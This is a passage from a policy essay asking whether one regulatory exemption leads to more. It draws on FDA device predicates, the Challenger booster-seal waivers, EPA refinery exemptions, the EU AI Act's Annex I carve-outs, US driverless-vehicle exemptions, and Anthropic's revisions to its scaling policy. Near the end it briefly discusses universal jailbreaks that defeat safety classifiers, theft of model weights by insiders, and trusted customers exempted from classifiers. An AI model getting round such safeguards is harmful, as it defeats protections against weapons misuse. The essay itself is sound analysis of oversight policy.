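AI medical devices have similar chains of predicates. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 168 such devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Of these, 159 came through 510(k), and three-quarters of the 168 were for radiology. The researchers could identify a main predicate for 155 devices. These relied on 141 different predicates, 50 of which didn't use machine learning. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based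 medical devices* (2023) found a similar pattern among devices cleared between 2019 and 2021, more than a third of which had an immediate predicate without AI or machine learning. In radiology, the AI's task also changed often along the chain.

The hospital regulator should worry about that last finding. A model that measures a tumour and one that decides which patient the radiologist sees first may both count as "radiology software", but they can fail in very different ways.

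A manufacturer can't use the 510(k) route without naming a predicate as precedent, but it is less clear how many devices depend on any particular predicate. A manufacturer with no suitable predicate can ask the FDA for De Novo review, as nine of the 168 did. The median wait was 372 days for De Novo and 151 days for 510(k). The devices in the two groups differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of having a predicate. But demand for software that reads scans would have existed either way, and the gap suggests that many manufacturers without a predicate would have reached the market later rather than not at all.

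The evidence on harm is mixed. About 11% of the 35,176 devices cleared through 510(k) between 2003 and 2018 later had a recall in one of the FDA's two more serious classes, according to RAPS. Many of those recalls could have had causes unrelated to the chain, such as a manufacturing fault. But the choice of predicate seems to matter. MedTech Dive reports that a device was 6.4 times as likely to have the most serious kind of recall if its predicate had had one. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* found more recalls among devices that cited more predicates, and fewer among those whose newest predicate had been on sale longer. AI devices do badly on that last measure, because half of the predicates behind the 2024 group had been on the market for 2.2 years or less. So far, though, only a few recalls may have involved the AI part of a device.

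Nothing has stopped the series as a whole. Of the four cases, this one helps the colleague most, because it shows that a regulator can move a long way in small steps without ever deciding to. But the surgical robot's family took decades to get that far, and the regulator was legally required to accept arguments from resemblance. The official who wants to exempt the hospital group would have no such duty unless the statute imposed one.

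### The Space Shuttle's booster seals

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters. From December 1982 NASA classed them as "Criticality 1", meaning that they had no backup and their failure could lead to the loss of the crew or the vehicle. After a flight in 1985, engineers found erosion on a secondary ring, which indicated that the primary seal had failed. That July NASA placed a launch constraint on mission 51-F and all later missions, formally barring them from flying until someone had dealt with the problem.

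The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, imposed these constraints and "regularly waived" them. The problem report that the Commission examined shows that the constraint was lifted for 51-F and then for five more missions: 51-I, 51-J, 61-A, 61-B and 61-C. On the next mission, 51-L, on 28 January 1986, a booster seal failed and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

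This is the most frightening of the four cases, and people who warn about exemptions have good reason to remember it. All six launches before the accident received waivers. The same manager could impose a launch constraint and lift it, and a handwritten note on the report read "constraint can be lifted by project manager". If an outsider had needed to approve the waivers, the manager would at least have had to explain the reasons for them.

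It is less clear that the first waiver caused the others. The entry for 51-F lists engineering grounds, including a leak check meant to confirm that the secondary ring was in place, and tests in which rings had survived erosion. Those grounds would have applied to 51-I even if 51-F had never flown. The Presidential Commission also traced the trouble much further back, to a faulty joint design that NASA and its contractor first failed to recognise, then failed to fix and finally treated as an acceptable risk. On that account, the waivers mostly reflected managers' existing belief that the risk was acceptable. Each safe landing may have strengthened that belief and made the next waiver easier to sign, but managers would then have been drawing a false lesson from experience, not following a duty to treat like cases alike.

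The waivers also didn't spread to increasingly dangerous cases. NASA took about the same risk each time. If each flight had, say, a 5% chance of disaster, six flights would carry a 26% chance of at least one, even though the sixth was no more dangerous than the first. The colleague's series differs because he thinks A0 is harmless and A4 is not. The closest parallel to the waivers would be a hospital group whose exemption was renewed every time it updated its model. The regulator could guard against that by having someone other than the original official review each renewal.

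### Small oil refineries

The Renewable Fuel Standard requires American refineries to blend renewable fuel into petrol and diesel or buy credits from companies that do. Congress exempted every small refinery, defined as one processing no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, until 2011. After that, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could extend a refinery's exemption if the requirement caused the refinery "disproportionate economic hardship", a phrase Congress never defined.

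The EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) describes what followed. In 2009, the Department of Energy reported that the quota caused no small refinery such hardship. Congress told the department to look again and consult the refineries, and in 2011 it found hardship at 14 of them. The EPA extended those 14 refineries' exemptions for 2011 and 2012. Other refineries then applied. To be consistent, the EPA judged them by the same scoring method, and it exempted ten more for 2011 and nine more for 2012.

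EPA exemptions for refineries grew in what looks like a small precedent cascade, but the growth didn't continue. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *EPA refinery exemptions reduced renewable fuel blending requirements in 2018*, the EPA approved fewer than ten petitions a year for 2013 to 2015 and refused nearly as many, then approved nearly 20 for 2016. By that time, Congress's spending committees had told the Department of Energy to recommend a half exemption for any refinery that failed either part of its hardship test, rather than requiring it to fail both. The Senate told the EPA to follow the department's recommendations. The EPA, which also cites "changing administration policies", went further and gave a full exemption whenever the department recommended half.

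The EPA still had the power to refuse exemptions after years of granting them, and in 2022 it reversed itself. That April and June, it denied 105 petitions from 39 refineries, reasoning that the refineries all passed the cost of the credits on to their customers and so suffered no hardship. It denied another 26 in 2023 for much the same reason.

In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington limited how the EPA could use that power when it threw out the agency's 2022 denials. It held that the EPA had considered only the cost of complying, not the refineries' wider economic hardship, and hadn't shown that these refineries recovered the whole cost. Neither objection was that past exemptions obliged the EPA to keep granting them. This is somewhat reassuring for a regulator that wants to turn down the second hospital, provided it looks at that hospital's evidence, but refusing every applicant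 on one general theory is riskier.

Exemptions came back under a new approach in August 2025.

| Decisions | Petitions | Full exemption | Half exemption | Denied | Ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 175 | 63 | 77 | 28 | 7 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 August 2026 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 31 August 2026 | 34 | 18 | 11 | 3 | 2 |

The figures come from the EPA (2025) for August 2025, the EPA (2025) for November, the EPA (2026) for 3 August and the document already cited for the last row. The EPA granted 186 of the 231 petitions in this table in full or in part, or about four in five, but it granted none in 2022 and 2023, so either period alone would give a misleading picture of how readily it grants exemptions. The law gave the EPA wide discretion throughout, while the agency's leadership, the wishes of Congress and what the courts would accept all changed.

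Two features kept the exemptions from spreading more widely. Only refineries that had received the original exemption could apply, and the court upheld that limit even though it threw out the denials. Each exemption also covered a single year, so a refinery had to prove hardship again to get another. The hospital regulator could copy both features, perhaps limiting exemptions to hospitals that were already running a model on the day the rule began.

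Whether the exemptions did harm depends partly on what one thinks of the fuel quota. The full and partial exemptions for 2025 released refineries from 1.76 billion credits' worth of obligations, which hurts sellers of renewable fuel. The EPA says its generous approach in the late 2010s ignored its own finding that refineries pass on the cost of credits. If that finding was right, some refineries got relief from a cost they weren't bearing. The exemptions weakened the policy, but they physically endangered nobody, and later officials could reverse them, whereas the loss of Challenger was irreversible.

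### What the cases have in common

| | Drones | Medical devices | Shuttle seals | Small refineries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Six film-making exemptions, September 2014 | Devices already on sale before 1976 | Waiver for 51-F, 1985 | Carve-out to 2011, then extensions for 14 refineries |
| Count | 5,541 in all | Over 3,000 clearances a year | Six missions in a row | 24 for 2011; under ten a year for 2013–15; none of the 131 petitions decided in 2022–23; 186 of 231 since August 2025 |
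| Did later decisions rely on earlier ones? | Yes, openly | Yes, by law | Unclear | At first, then very little |
| Main driver | Demand, and a rule already on its way | Precedent, with demand behind it | A belief that the risk was acceptable | Congress, changes of government and the courts |
| What stopped it | A general rule, August 2016 | Nothing so far | The accident | Denials in 2022, until a court threw them out |
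| Outcome | Weak supervision, probably a net benefit | Mostly routine products, some serious failures | Seven deaths | A weaker quota |

Precedent had the most influence on requests that were nearly identical to earlier ones. The FAA and the FDA both made it faster to approve a familiar case than a new one, and both received many familiar cases. This supports the link from A0 to A1. In the chains of medical device approvals, small differences added up because nobody had to compare the latest device with the first, which gives some support to the link from A1 to A2.

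None of the cases offers much support for the last link, A4. The drone rule did eventually open commercial flying to almost anyone who could pass a test, which is superficially similar. But the FAA got there by drafting a rule, reading more than 4,600 public comments and writing new safety conditions, not by granting one exemption too many. At A4 the colleague imagines general models with no test at all, and he could object if a regulator held a public consultation on that.

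The clearest precedents were at the FAA, which cited its earlier decisions in letter after letter, and the result was some badly supervised drones. The worst result was at NASA, where seven people died, though it is doubtful that precedent had much effect there. The danger depends far more on what is exempted than on how many exemptions there are or how closely each one follows the last. An official should therefore spend at least as long checking whether the diagnostic model is really harmless as worrying about the second applicant.

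### Why famous cascades are a biased sample

Four cases can show that an outcome is possible but not how common it is. All four left long records because officials kept granting exemptions or because people died. An agency that exempted one company and never received another request would have left little more than a letter in its files. Coglianese and colleagues found that agencies seldom publish their exemptions where researchers can search for them, so such cases are especially easy to miss.

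Researchers often add to the bias by starting with the disaster and working backwards. If we begin with the recalled hip implant, we are bound to find a chain of predicates, because almost every device has one. The chains behind thousands of satisfactory devices would look similar, but nobody has a reason to trace them. The same problem affects recall statistics more generally. RAPS reports that 6.1% of recalled devices cited a predicate that had itself been recalled. To judge whether this is evidence of inherited danger, we need the rate for devices of all kinds, and Lefkovich and Rothenberg quote one estimate of about 4.3%. The two figures come from different research and may not be strictly comparable, but the gap between them is much less alarming than the 6.1% alone.

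Tracing the devices forwards gives a different impression. Almarie and colleagues counted 692 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2023. In 2024, 91 AI devices served as the main predicate for a new one. Even if all 91 were among those 692, only about 13% of the earlier devices had a direct AI descendant that year, and most of those had just one. Some of the others will have had descendants in other years, so the figure doesn't measure how many chains eventually die out. It does show that most possible first steps were not followed by a second one straight away, which we couldn't learn by tracing only the ancestors of later devices.

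A fair base rate for the hospital regulator would have to include every first exemption from some defined group of rules, even those that were not followed by another step. A researcher might take all safety rules that US federal agencies adopted in a given decade, find the first exemption from each and follow it for ten years. She would need to decide in advance what counted as another step. If she counted any later exemption, she would group 51-I, which repeated the same risk, with a medical chain that had moved to a new kind of product, which is the sort of change the colleague is predicting.

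She would also have to count cascades, not individual exemptions. The FAA's 5,541 exemptions all came from one agency using one power in one period, so they are a single case of an exemption that multiplied. Counting them as thousands of independent cases would make cascades look almost certain. For the refineries, the EPA had to reconsider many of the petitions it denied in 2022 and 2023 after the courts intervened, so adding up all its decisions would count some petitions twice, once as a refusal and once, probably, as an exemption.

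The hardest part would be finding out what happens when a regulator refuses the first request. Without that comparison, the first exemption can seem to have led to later ones when a common cause produced them all. If rules weaken just as often after a refusal as after an exemption, the first exemption isn't what weakens them. The drone case suggests that a common cause can be mistaken for a precedent, because Congress had ordered the general rule before the FAA exempted anybody.

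Even a good comparison group would be flawed, because regulators don't choose at random which exemptions to grant. They probably refuse the requests that look most likely to spread and grant the ones that look contained. Exemptions would then seem less dangerous than they are, since the dangerous ones would mostly be missing from the record. Industry pressure can create the opposite bias. A regulator under heavy pressure may be more likely to grant both the first exemption and later ones, so the first would seem to have caused exemptions that were due to the pressure. To limit these biases, a researcher would want pairs of similar requests that were assigned, more or less by chance, to a lenient official and a strict one.

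*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* covers every device the FDA cleared through 510(k) over sixteen years, recalled or not, and examines which features were associated with a recall. It doesn't show what would have happened with devices the FDA turned away. But unlike the Challenger case, it gives the colleague a count of the times officials said yes and nothing much went wrong.

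## Exemptions in AI law

Exemptions from AI rules are too recent for anyone to have followed one for ten years. But the European Union's AI Act already has a first exemption, and several industries have asked for the same treatment. They gave their reasons in published requests, so we can check how far they relied on precedent.

### The high-risk rules and Section B

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and places little or no burden on most others, according to *AI Act*, an official guide from the European Commission. Makers of "high-risk" systems have the heaviest duties. They must manage risks, check their training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust.

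Under the EU AI Act, AI can be high-risk because of what people use it for, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams, or because it is part of a regulated product. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI in a product is high-risk if one of the laws listed in Annex I covers the product and requires an outside body to assess it. Software that reads medical scans nearly always meets both conditions. The hospital group's model would therefore be high-risk, although the assessors would mostly check whether its diagnoses were reliable, not whether it could help an attacker.

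Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. In 2024, Section A listed twelve laws on products such as machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Makers of these products have to follow both the AI Act and the product law. Section B lists the laws on cars, aircraft, marine equipment and a few other means of transport, and for most purposes the Act doesn't apply to these products directly. The EU is supposed to write matching requirements into each product's own law, which will happen "in due course", according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

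Section B is thus an exemption with a commitment to add the high-risk requirements later through other laws. A car maker, for example, doesn't have to meet them until they are written into car law, and how much protection the public loses depends on how soon and how faithfully that happens.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, whose high-risk rules had not yet started to apply. Technical standards were late, and many countries hadn't set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The bill, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, would mainly have postponed the high-risk rules. In December the Commission separately proposed a revision of the medical device laws that would move those devices from Section A to Section B. BVMed, the German device makers' association, called this "a more coherent structural solution".

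The European Parliament went much further, voting in March 2026 to abolish Section A and move every product in it to Section B. The Council, in which national governments negotiate, wanted most products to stay under both sets of rules. Talks collapsed over this at the end of April (Köver, 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*), and the two sides reached a deal on the night of 6 May. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, 2026, press release *AI Act*). The governments approved it on 29 June, and the law has been in force since 27 July.

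The deal moved one of the twelve laws, the machinery law. The Commission now has to add AI requirements to that law through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can veto. Those requirements should apply by 2 August 2028. According to a commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the act must carry over the high-risk requirements and the duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

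Other companies mostly got more time. The high-risk duties for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products from August 2027 to August 2028. The law also weakened companies' duty to make sure staff understand AI, and now only requires them to take measures to support staff learning. It narrowed the term "safety component", which helps decide which products contain high-risk AI, to exclude components that only assist the user, improve performance or add convenience.

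### Whether machinery makers cited cars and aircraft

VDMA, which represents German machinery makers, based its case on paperwork rather than precedent. In a position paper written during the negotiations, it asked legislators to move "at least" the machinery law, and called a merger of the two sections the "most elegant way" to deal with overlapping rules. The paper doesn't mention cars or aircraft. VDMA's deputy director also gave paperwork as the reason in plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, warning of "burdensome double regulation".

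DIGITALEUROPE, a broader trade association for technology and industrial companies, did use the precedent. Its *Q&A* (2026), published in April, answered critics of the merger by pointing out that nobody complained about how the Act treated AI in cars and aircraft. It argued that if Section B worked for vehicles, there was "no principled reason" to keep medical devices and machinery out of it. This is the arbitrary results argument from Walton's list, used here by an applicant seeking an exemption rather than an official refusing one.

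The comparison was weaker than it sounded, because in April 2026 the high-risk rules hadn't started to apply to any product, so nobody could yet know how well Section B worked for cars. Critics also objected that Section B was designed for a different kind of product law. DIGITALEUROPE replied that Section B already contained a law of the same kind as those in Section A, the one on marine equipment. But a few lines later, it grouped marine equipment with the laws that are not of that kind.

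Section B probably helped the machinery makers more because it already existed than because it set a precedent. Legislators could move one entry from one list to another and rely on provisions already in the Act, so they didn't have to invent a new legal arrangement or argue about its wording. This is closer to Volokh's example of a city that had already paid for its cameras than to a court that feels bound by an earlier ruling.

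The other likely cause is political pressure. Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules* reports that ten countries, including Germany, France and Italy, pressed the EU to clarify how the Act overlaps with machinery law, and that the European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, wanted all industrial sectors moved. That pressure would have existed without Section B, though it might have led to a longer delay instead of a carve-out.

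DIGITALEUROPE made the same request for medical devices and machinery, and gave the same reason for both, but the legislators granted it only for machinery. This is the best evidence that precedent alone didn't decide the matter. A legislature loses little by being inconsistent, so the split is much as one would expect.

The new law also gives a rather empty reason for the move. It cites "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector" and the need to simplify the rules, but doesn't explain what is specific about machinery. Although this reason names only machinery, toy makers can say that toys have a specific nature too, and the text gives legislators no basis for turning them down.

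### What the other industries obtained

Medical-device makers objected at once. On 7 May, MedTech Europe, the European association of device makers, complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had secured an exemption "following sustained pressure from Germany" and that medical devices had not. In a press release the same day, *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the result for machinery but warned that medical technology had been "left behind". The colleague expects similar complaints from a second hospital.

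Yet neither association based its case on equal treatment. MedTech Europe repeated its earlier argument that the device laws are already strict and that a second set of rules adds cost but not safety. It also said it would pursue the same request in the revision of the device laws.

The dates suggest that the machinery deal didn't prompt the requests to move medical devices. The Commission had proposed moving them in December 2025, five months before that deal. Like the Dutch paediatricians in van der Burg's example, the device makers were already asking before the decision that might seem to have encouraged them. The Commission's proposals would have moved medical devices but not machinery, and the legislators did the reverse.

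The revision is still going through the legislative process. Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The governments adopted their own position on 8 December 2026, and the testing association TÜV-Verband warned the same day, in *Medizinprodukte*, that this position would lower the safety requirements for AI. It had already warned in September of a "sector exit" for medical devices. TÜV-Verband's members earn money from testing products, as DIGITALEUROPE points out, but doctors have similar worries. The German Medical Association (2026) objects that the Commission's proposal would exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act, including the duties of the hospitals and practices that use them. Health Action International opposed Parliament's version of the move in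 *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), arguing that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that give it meaning.

If the device makers win an exemption, the earlier one for machinery may have helped them. A legislator who voted for the machinery exemption in June will find it awkward to call one for devices unthinkable. But she may have supported both from the start. A majority in Parliament voted for both in March.

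Makers of toys, lifts and watercraft didn't get an exemption either, though DIGITALEUROPE's proposed merger would have covered them along with everything else in Section A. Instead, they and the medical-device makers got a procedure that lets the Commission limit particular duties under the AI Act where a product's own law gives equivalent protection. The Commission must make sure that the overall level of protection doesn't fall.

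According to Köver, the European consumer organisation BEUC sees this procedure as a back door for future deregulation, because the Commission could use it to take more AI systems out of the Act without new legislation. The fear is reasonable, since asking the Commission for relief will be easier than getting a bill through Parliament. But the test is much stricter than the one machinery had to pass. A toy maker, for example, has to cite a rule in toy law that already does the same job. TÜV's AI laboratory found that eleven of the twelve laws in Section A contained no requirements specific to AI, so for now most applicants would have no such rule to cite.

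The boundary of the new exemption may also be unclear. In June, Sidley asked in *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption* (2026) whether it might extend to surgical robots, which are machines in the ordinary sense. The natural answer is no, because the law treats them as medical devices, and the Commission's guide still gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of high-risk AI. But if a company's lawyers persuaded an authority otherwise, medical products could begin to leave the regime without anyone having voted for that change.

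| Products | Before the Omnibus | What industry asked for | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, aircraft, marine equipment | Section B | No change | Still in Section B |
| Machinery | Section A | Section B | Section B, with AI duties due in machinery law by August 2028 |
| Medical devices | Section A | Section B | Refused in May; second attempt under way |
| Toys, lifts, watercraft | Section A | Section B, through a merger of the two lists | Refused, but the Commission may remove duplicate duties |

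### The same law also became stricter

Early in 2026, users of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, made millions of sexualised fakes of real people within days. Spain proposed adding a ban to the Omnibus. In written comments collected in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the aim, while Finland objected that new prohibitions would delay the bill.

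The ban Spain sought takes effect in December 2026. It prohibits companies from selling AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also covers general systems if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use them to produce such images and the maker hasn't taken adequate precautions. The Act now prohibits nine practices instead of eight.

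The legislators also kept a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to drop. If a company decides that its system isn't high-risk even though it falls in a high-risk area, the company must still enter it in a public register. Anyone who suspects that companies exempt themselves too easily can at least see which companies have claimed the exemption.

The ban shows that legislators who were loosening a law could tighten it in the same vote. The vote might be an example of the two-sided bargain Volokh recommends. But the ban is weak evidence of whether product exemptions will spread, since the case for stopping sexualised fakes has nothing to do with duplicate paperwork for machinery. The refusals are better evidence, because eleven laws stayed in Section A even though their industries could give nearly the same reasons as the machinery makers and had a majority in Parliament behind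 them.

The dispute also didn't involve general-purpose models, the European equivalent of the models at A4. The rules for the most powerful of these models have applied since August 2025, and the industry groups arguing over Annex I weren't asking to change them.

### How much protection the machinery carve-out removed

Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake, leaving no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The Confederation complains that AI safeguards for machinery are now unsettled until August 2028 and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will restore them. Ståhl and Romani also fear that legislators will narrow the definition of "safety component"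 again, until it excludes even AI-supported braking.

The complaint about limbo is weaker than it looks. The high-risk duties for every product now start in August 2028, so if the Commission meets its deadline, forklifts will get their AI rules on the same day as medical devices. Workers would have lost a year to the general delay even without the carve-out. The present definition also still covers AI meant to prevent collisions. The unions' complaint about content is stronger. Before July the law itself set the requirements for machinery, but now they depend on a text that the Commission hasn't finished. Ståhl and Romani add that manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but that a standard can't create a protection the law doesn't guarantee.

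DIGITALEUROPE replies that industry never asked for less safety and that the merger would have changed only the procedure. It estimates that a 50-person firm that adds an AI safety component would face first-year costs of almost €600,000 under two sets of rules. It also says that only about 20 of the 44 bodies that assess medical devices plan to seek approval to assess AI, so manufacturers could struggle to find one that can do both. These are serious problems, and the shortage of assessors resembles the queue that led the hospital group to ask for its exemption. But more assessors would help with the queue without moving any product to Section B.

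Industry isn't satisfied with what it got either. During the talks, VDMA warned that it would rather keep the original text than accept a complicated halfway solution, a real example of the all-or-nothing preferences in Volokh's voting models. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports companies' complaints that the EU's whole simplification programme is too slow, too costly and too complicated.

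Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Omnibus's changes to the Act "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus delayed the rules without fixing this. Her view weighs against seeing the Omnibus as the start of a slippery slope, because on her account the rules will take effect late but nearly unchanged.

She is probably right about most products but less so about machinery. A delay can be cosmetic if the duties then take effect as planned, but machinery makers now fall under a different law, and a weak delegated act would leave them with lighter duties than everyone else. The carve-out will have changed little beyond the paperwork if the Commission's forthcoming draft copies across all the high-risk requirements, but any omissions would give device makers a much better precedent than the one they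 have now.

So far, the exemption for cars and aircraft has led to one for machinery, though an existing legal route and considerable political pressure also helped. The machinery exemption did not lead to one for medical devices in May 2026, but the revision of the device laws could still create one.

### Driverless vehicles in the United States

American regulators wrote their car safety standards for vehicles with drivers, so the standards require equipment such as mirrors. A manufacturer can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for a temporary exemption. Federal law generally limits each exemption to two years and 2,500 vehicles a year, though the manufacturer can apply to renew it.

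NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, first exempted a driverless vehicle from some of its safety standards in February 2020. The exemption allowed Nuro to build a small delivery robot without mirrors or the usual kind of windscreen. The robot carries only goods, so it has no occupants who need to see through a windscreen or could be hurt by a broken one. These grounds were narrow, and a company that wanted to carry passengers could not truthfully have cited them. NHTSA also required Nuro to report on how the robots performed.

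Further exemptions came slowly. General Motors asked for exemptions for cars without steering wheels in 2018 and again in 2022, but withdrew both requests before NHTSA decided. In August 2025 the agency finally exempted a robotaxi with no manual controls, made by Amazon's subsidiary Zoox, for demonstrations only. It used a separate programme that had previously been open only to imported vehicles. By then a new administration was promoting driverless cars, which explains the timing better than an exemption for a delivery robot five and a half years earlier.

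Companies have also tried to get the limit of 2,500 raised. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised it in stages to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate never passed its own version. In early 2026 the limit was still 2,500, and House members were considering raising it to 90,000. The 2017 bill came more than two years before the Nuro exemption, so that exemption can't have created the demand for a higher limit.

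The limit has held partly because only Congress can raise it above 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer, however many exemptions NHTSA grants. The limit also matters less than it appears to. Waymo's robotaxis still have steering wheels and mirrors, so they need no exemption from these standards. In 2022 NHTSA rewrote some of its crash standards to allow for vehicles without manual controls, which reduced the need for exemptions much as the drone rule did.

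Exempting delivery robots therefore did lead to exempting robotaxis, though the connection was weak and the second exemption came by a different legal route. By early 2026, exemptions for small fleets had not led to exemptions for mass production.

### Renewable waivers for AI companies

In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations that stood in the way of a product. A waiver would last two years. The company could renew it four times, for ten years in all.

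Companies would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would pass each request to the agency responsible for the rule. If the agency missed its deadline, the office could assume the agency had no objection. A company the agency turned down could appeal to the office. Applicants would have to describe their product's risks and how they planned to reduce them, and report any harm the product caused.

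Under rules like these, the invented regulator would have to act to refuse an exemption, whereas at present the hospital group gets nothing until an official approves its request. The group could become exempt because an overworked official never reviewed its request, and the White House could overturn even a well-argued refusal. Exemptions could then multiply without anybody citing the first one. This is the added authority argument, and it is a good one here because the power to waive rules would pass to an office with no responsibility for enforcing them.

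Supporters can answer that every waiver would expire and that the reports would replace guesswork with evidence. The White House office would also tell Congress each year which rules it had waived, so that Congress could consider changing them for everyone. A critic will see this as a slippery slope written into law, from a waiver for one company to repeal for all. But if a rule turned out to protect nobody, repealing it would be right, and Congress would have to vote on it openly. The weak point is the evidence, because companies would choose which products to put forward and would probably start with the safest.

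The SANDBOX Act was still in committee in early 2026, but some states already have smaller schemes. Since 2024, Utah has allowed its AI office to negotiate temporary relief from state rules with individual companies. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 lets companies test AI systems for up to three years with some state rules suspended. If Congress passed both the SANDBOX Act and the Senate draft on blocking unsafe models, companies might be able to seek waivers from the new testing rules, unless Congress excluded those rules from the waivers.

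There is no federal waiver to renew or cite, so the claim that a temporary waiver leads to a permanent one has not been tested.

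## Exceptions AI companies make to their own safety rules

When an AI company considers an exception to its own safety policy, one of its teams makes the request and its executives decide. The executives can then rewrite the policy to allow the exception.

Anthropic provided a small example in 2024, when it loosened two safety requirements it hadn't fully met. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a framework for managing catastrophic risks first published in September 2023, called for tests of dangerous capabilities every three months. A year later Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and the October 2024 edition extended the interval to six months. Anthropic also admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to leave the required sixfold safety margin, and the new edition dropped that fixed margin.

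Missing the deadline by three days probably endangered nobody, and Anthropic had a sensible reason to allow more time between tests, since its teams were rushing them instead of improving them. But Anthropic itself judged the lapse harmless and chose the new deadline.

Exemptions for a single model are hard to find, because a company that can amend a rule for all its models has little need to excuse one. Anthropic does exempt some trusted customers from its classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to set criteria for these users and show that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equal assurance. This is a little like A3, where general models go only to research customers, but nobody at A3 has to put anything in place of the missing test.

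Most other exceptions are either carve-outs or open revisions, in which the company changes a rule and announces that it has done so.

### Which thieves Anthropic has to stop

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or similar weapons. It includes security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy without safeguards.

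Before 14 May 2025, the security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it must stop. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect that day, excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. It defines "sophisticated" insiders as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill. The standard still lists employees among the attackers it must stop, but a footnote excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights.

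Anthropic said the weapons threat depends on large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It also thought few employees could steal a model. This reasoning is plausible if a thief keeps the model's weights private, but weaker if the thief posts them online, because a single theft would then give everyone an unguarded model.

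The change is a carve-out because the rule no longer covers a whole class of attackers. Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it, since it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. The company called the change a minor revision.

The exemption doesn't seem to have led to wider ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of the most capable models protect them even against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. This is much stricter than the 2025 standard, but it is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it if other developers don't.

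### The promise to pause

The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. In the 2025 edition, Anthropic wrote more specifically that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

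Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI call the new version the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

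Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic can't yet match them.

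That leaves out close competitors whose safeguards are weak or unknown, which may well be the usual situation. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it. In a post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) added that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for later models alone. It cited a statement in a RAND report that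 the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

This was an open revision. Anthropic published the old and new texts and gave its reasons, and no single model got special treatment.

### Clauses about rivals

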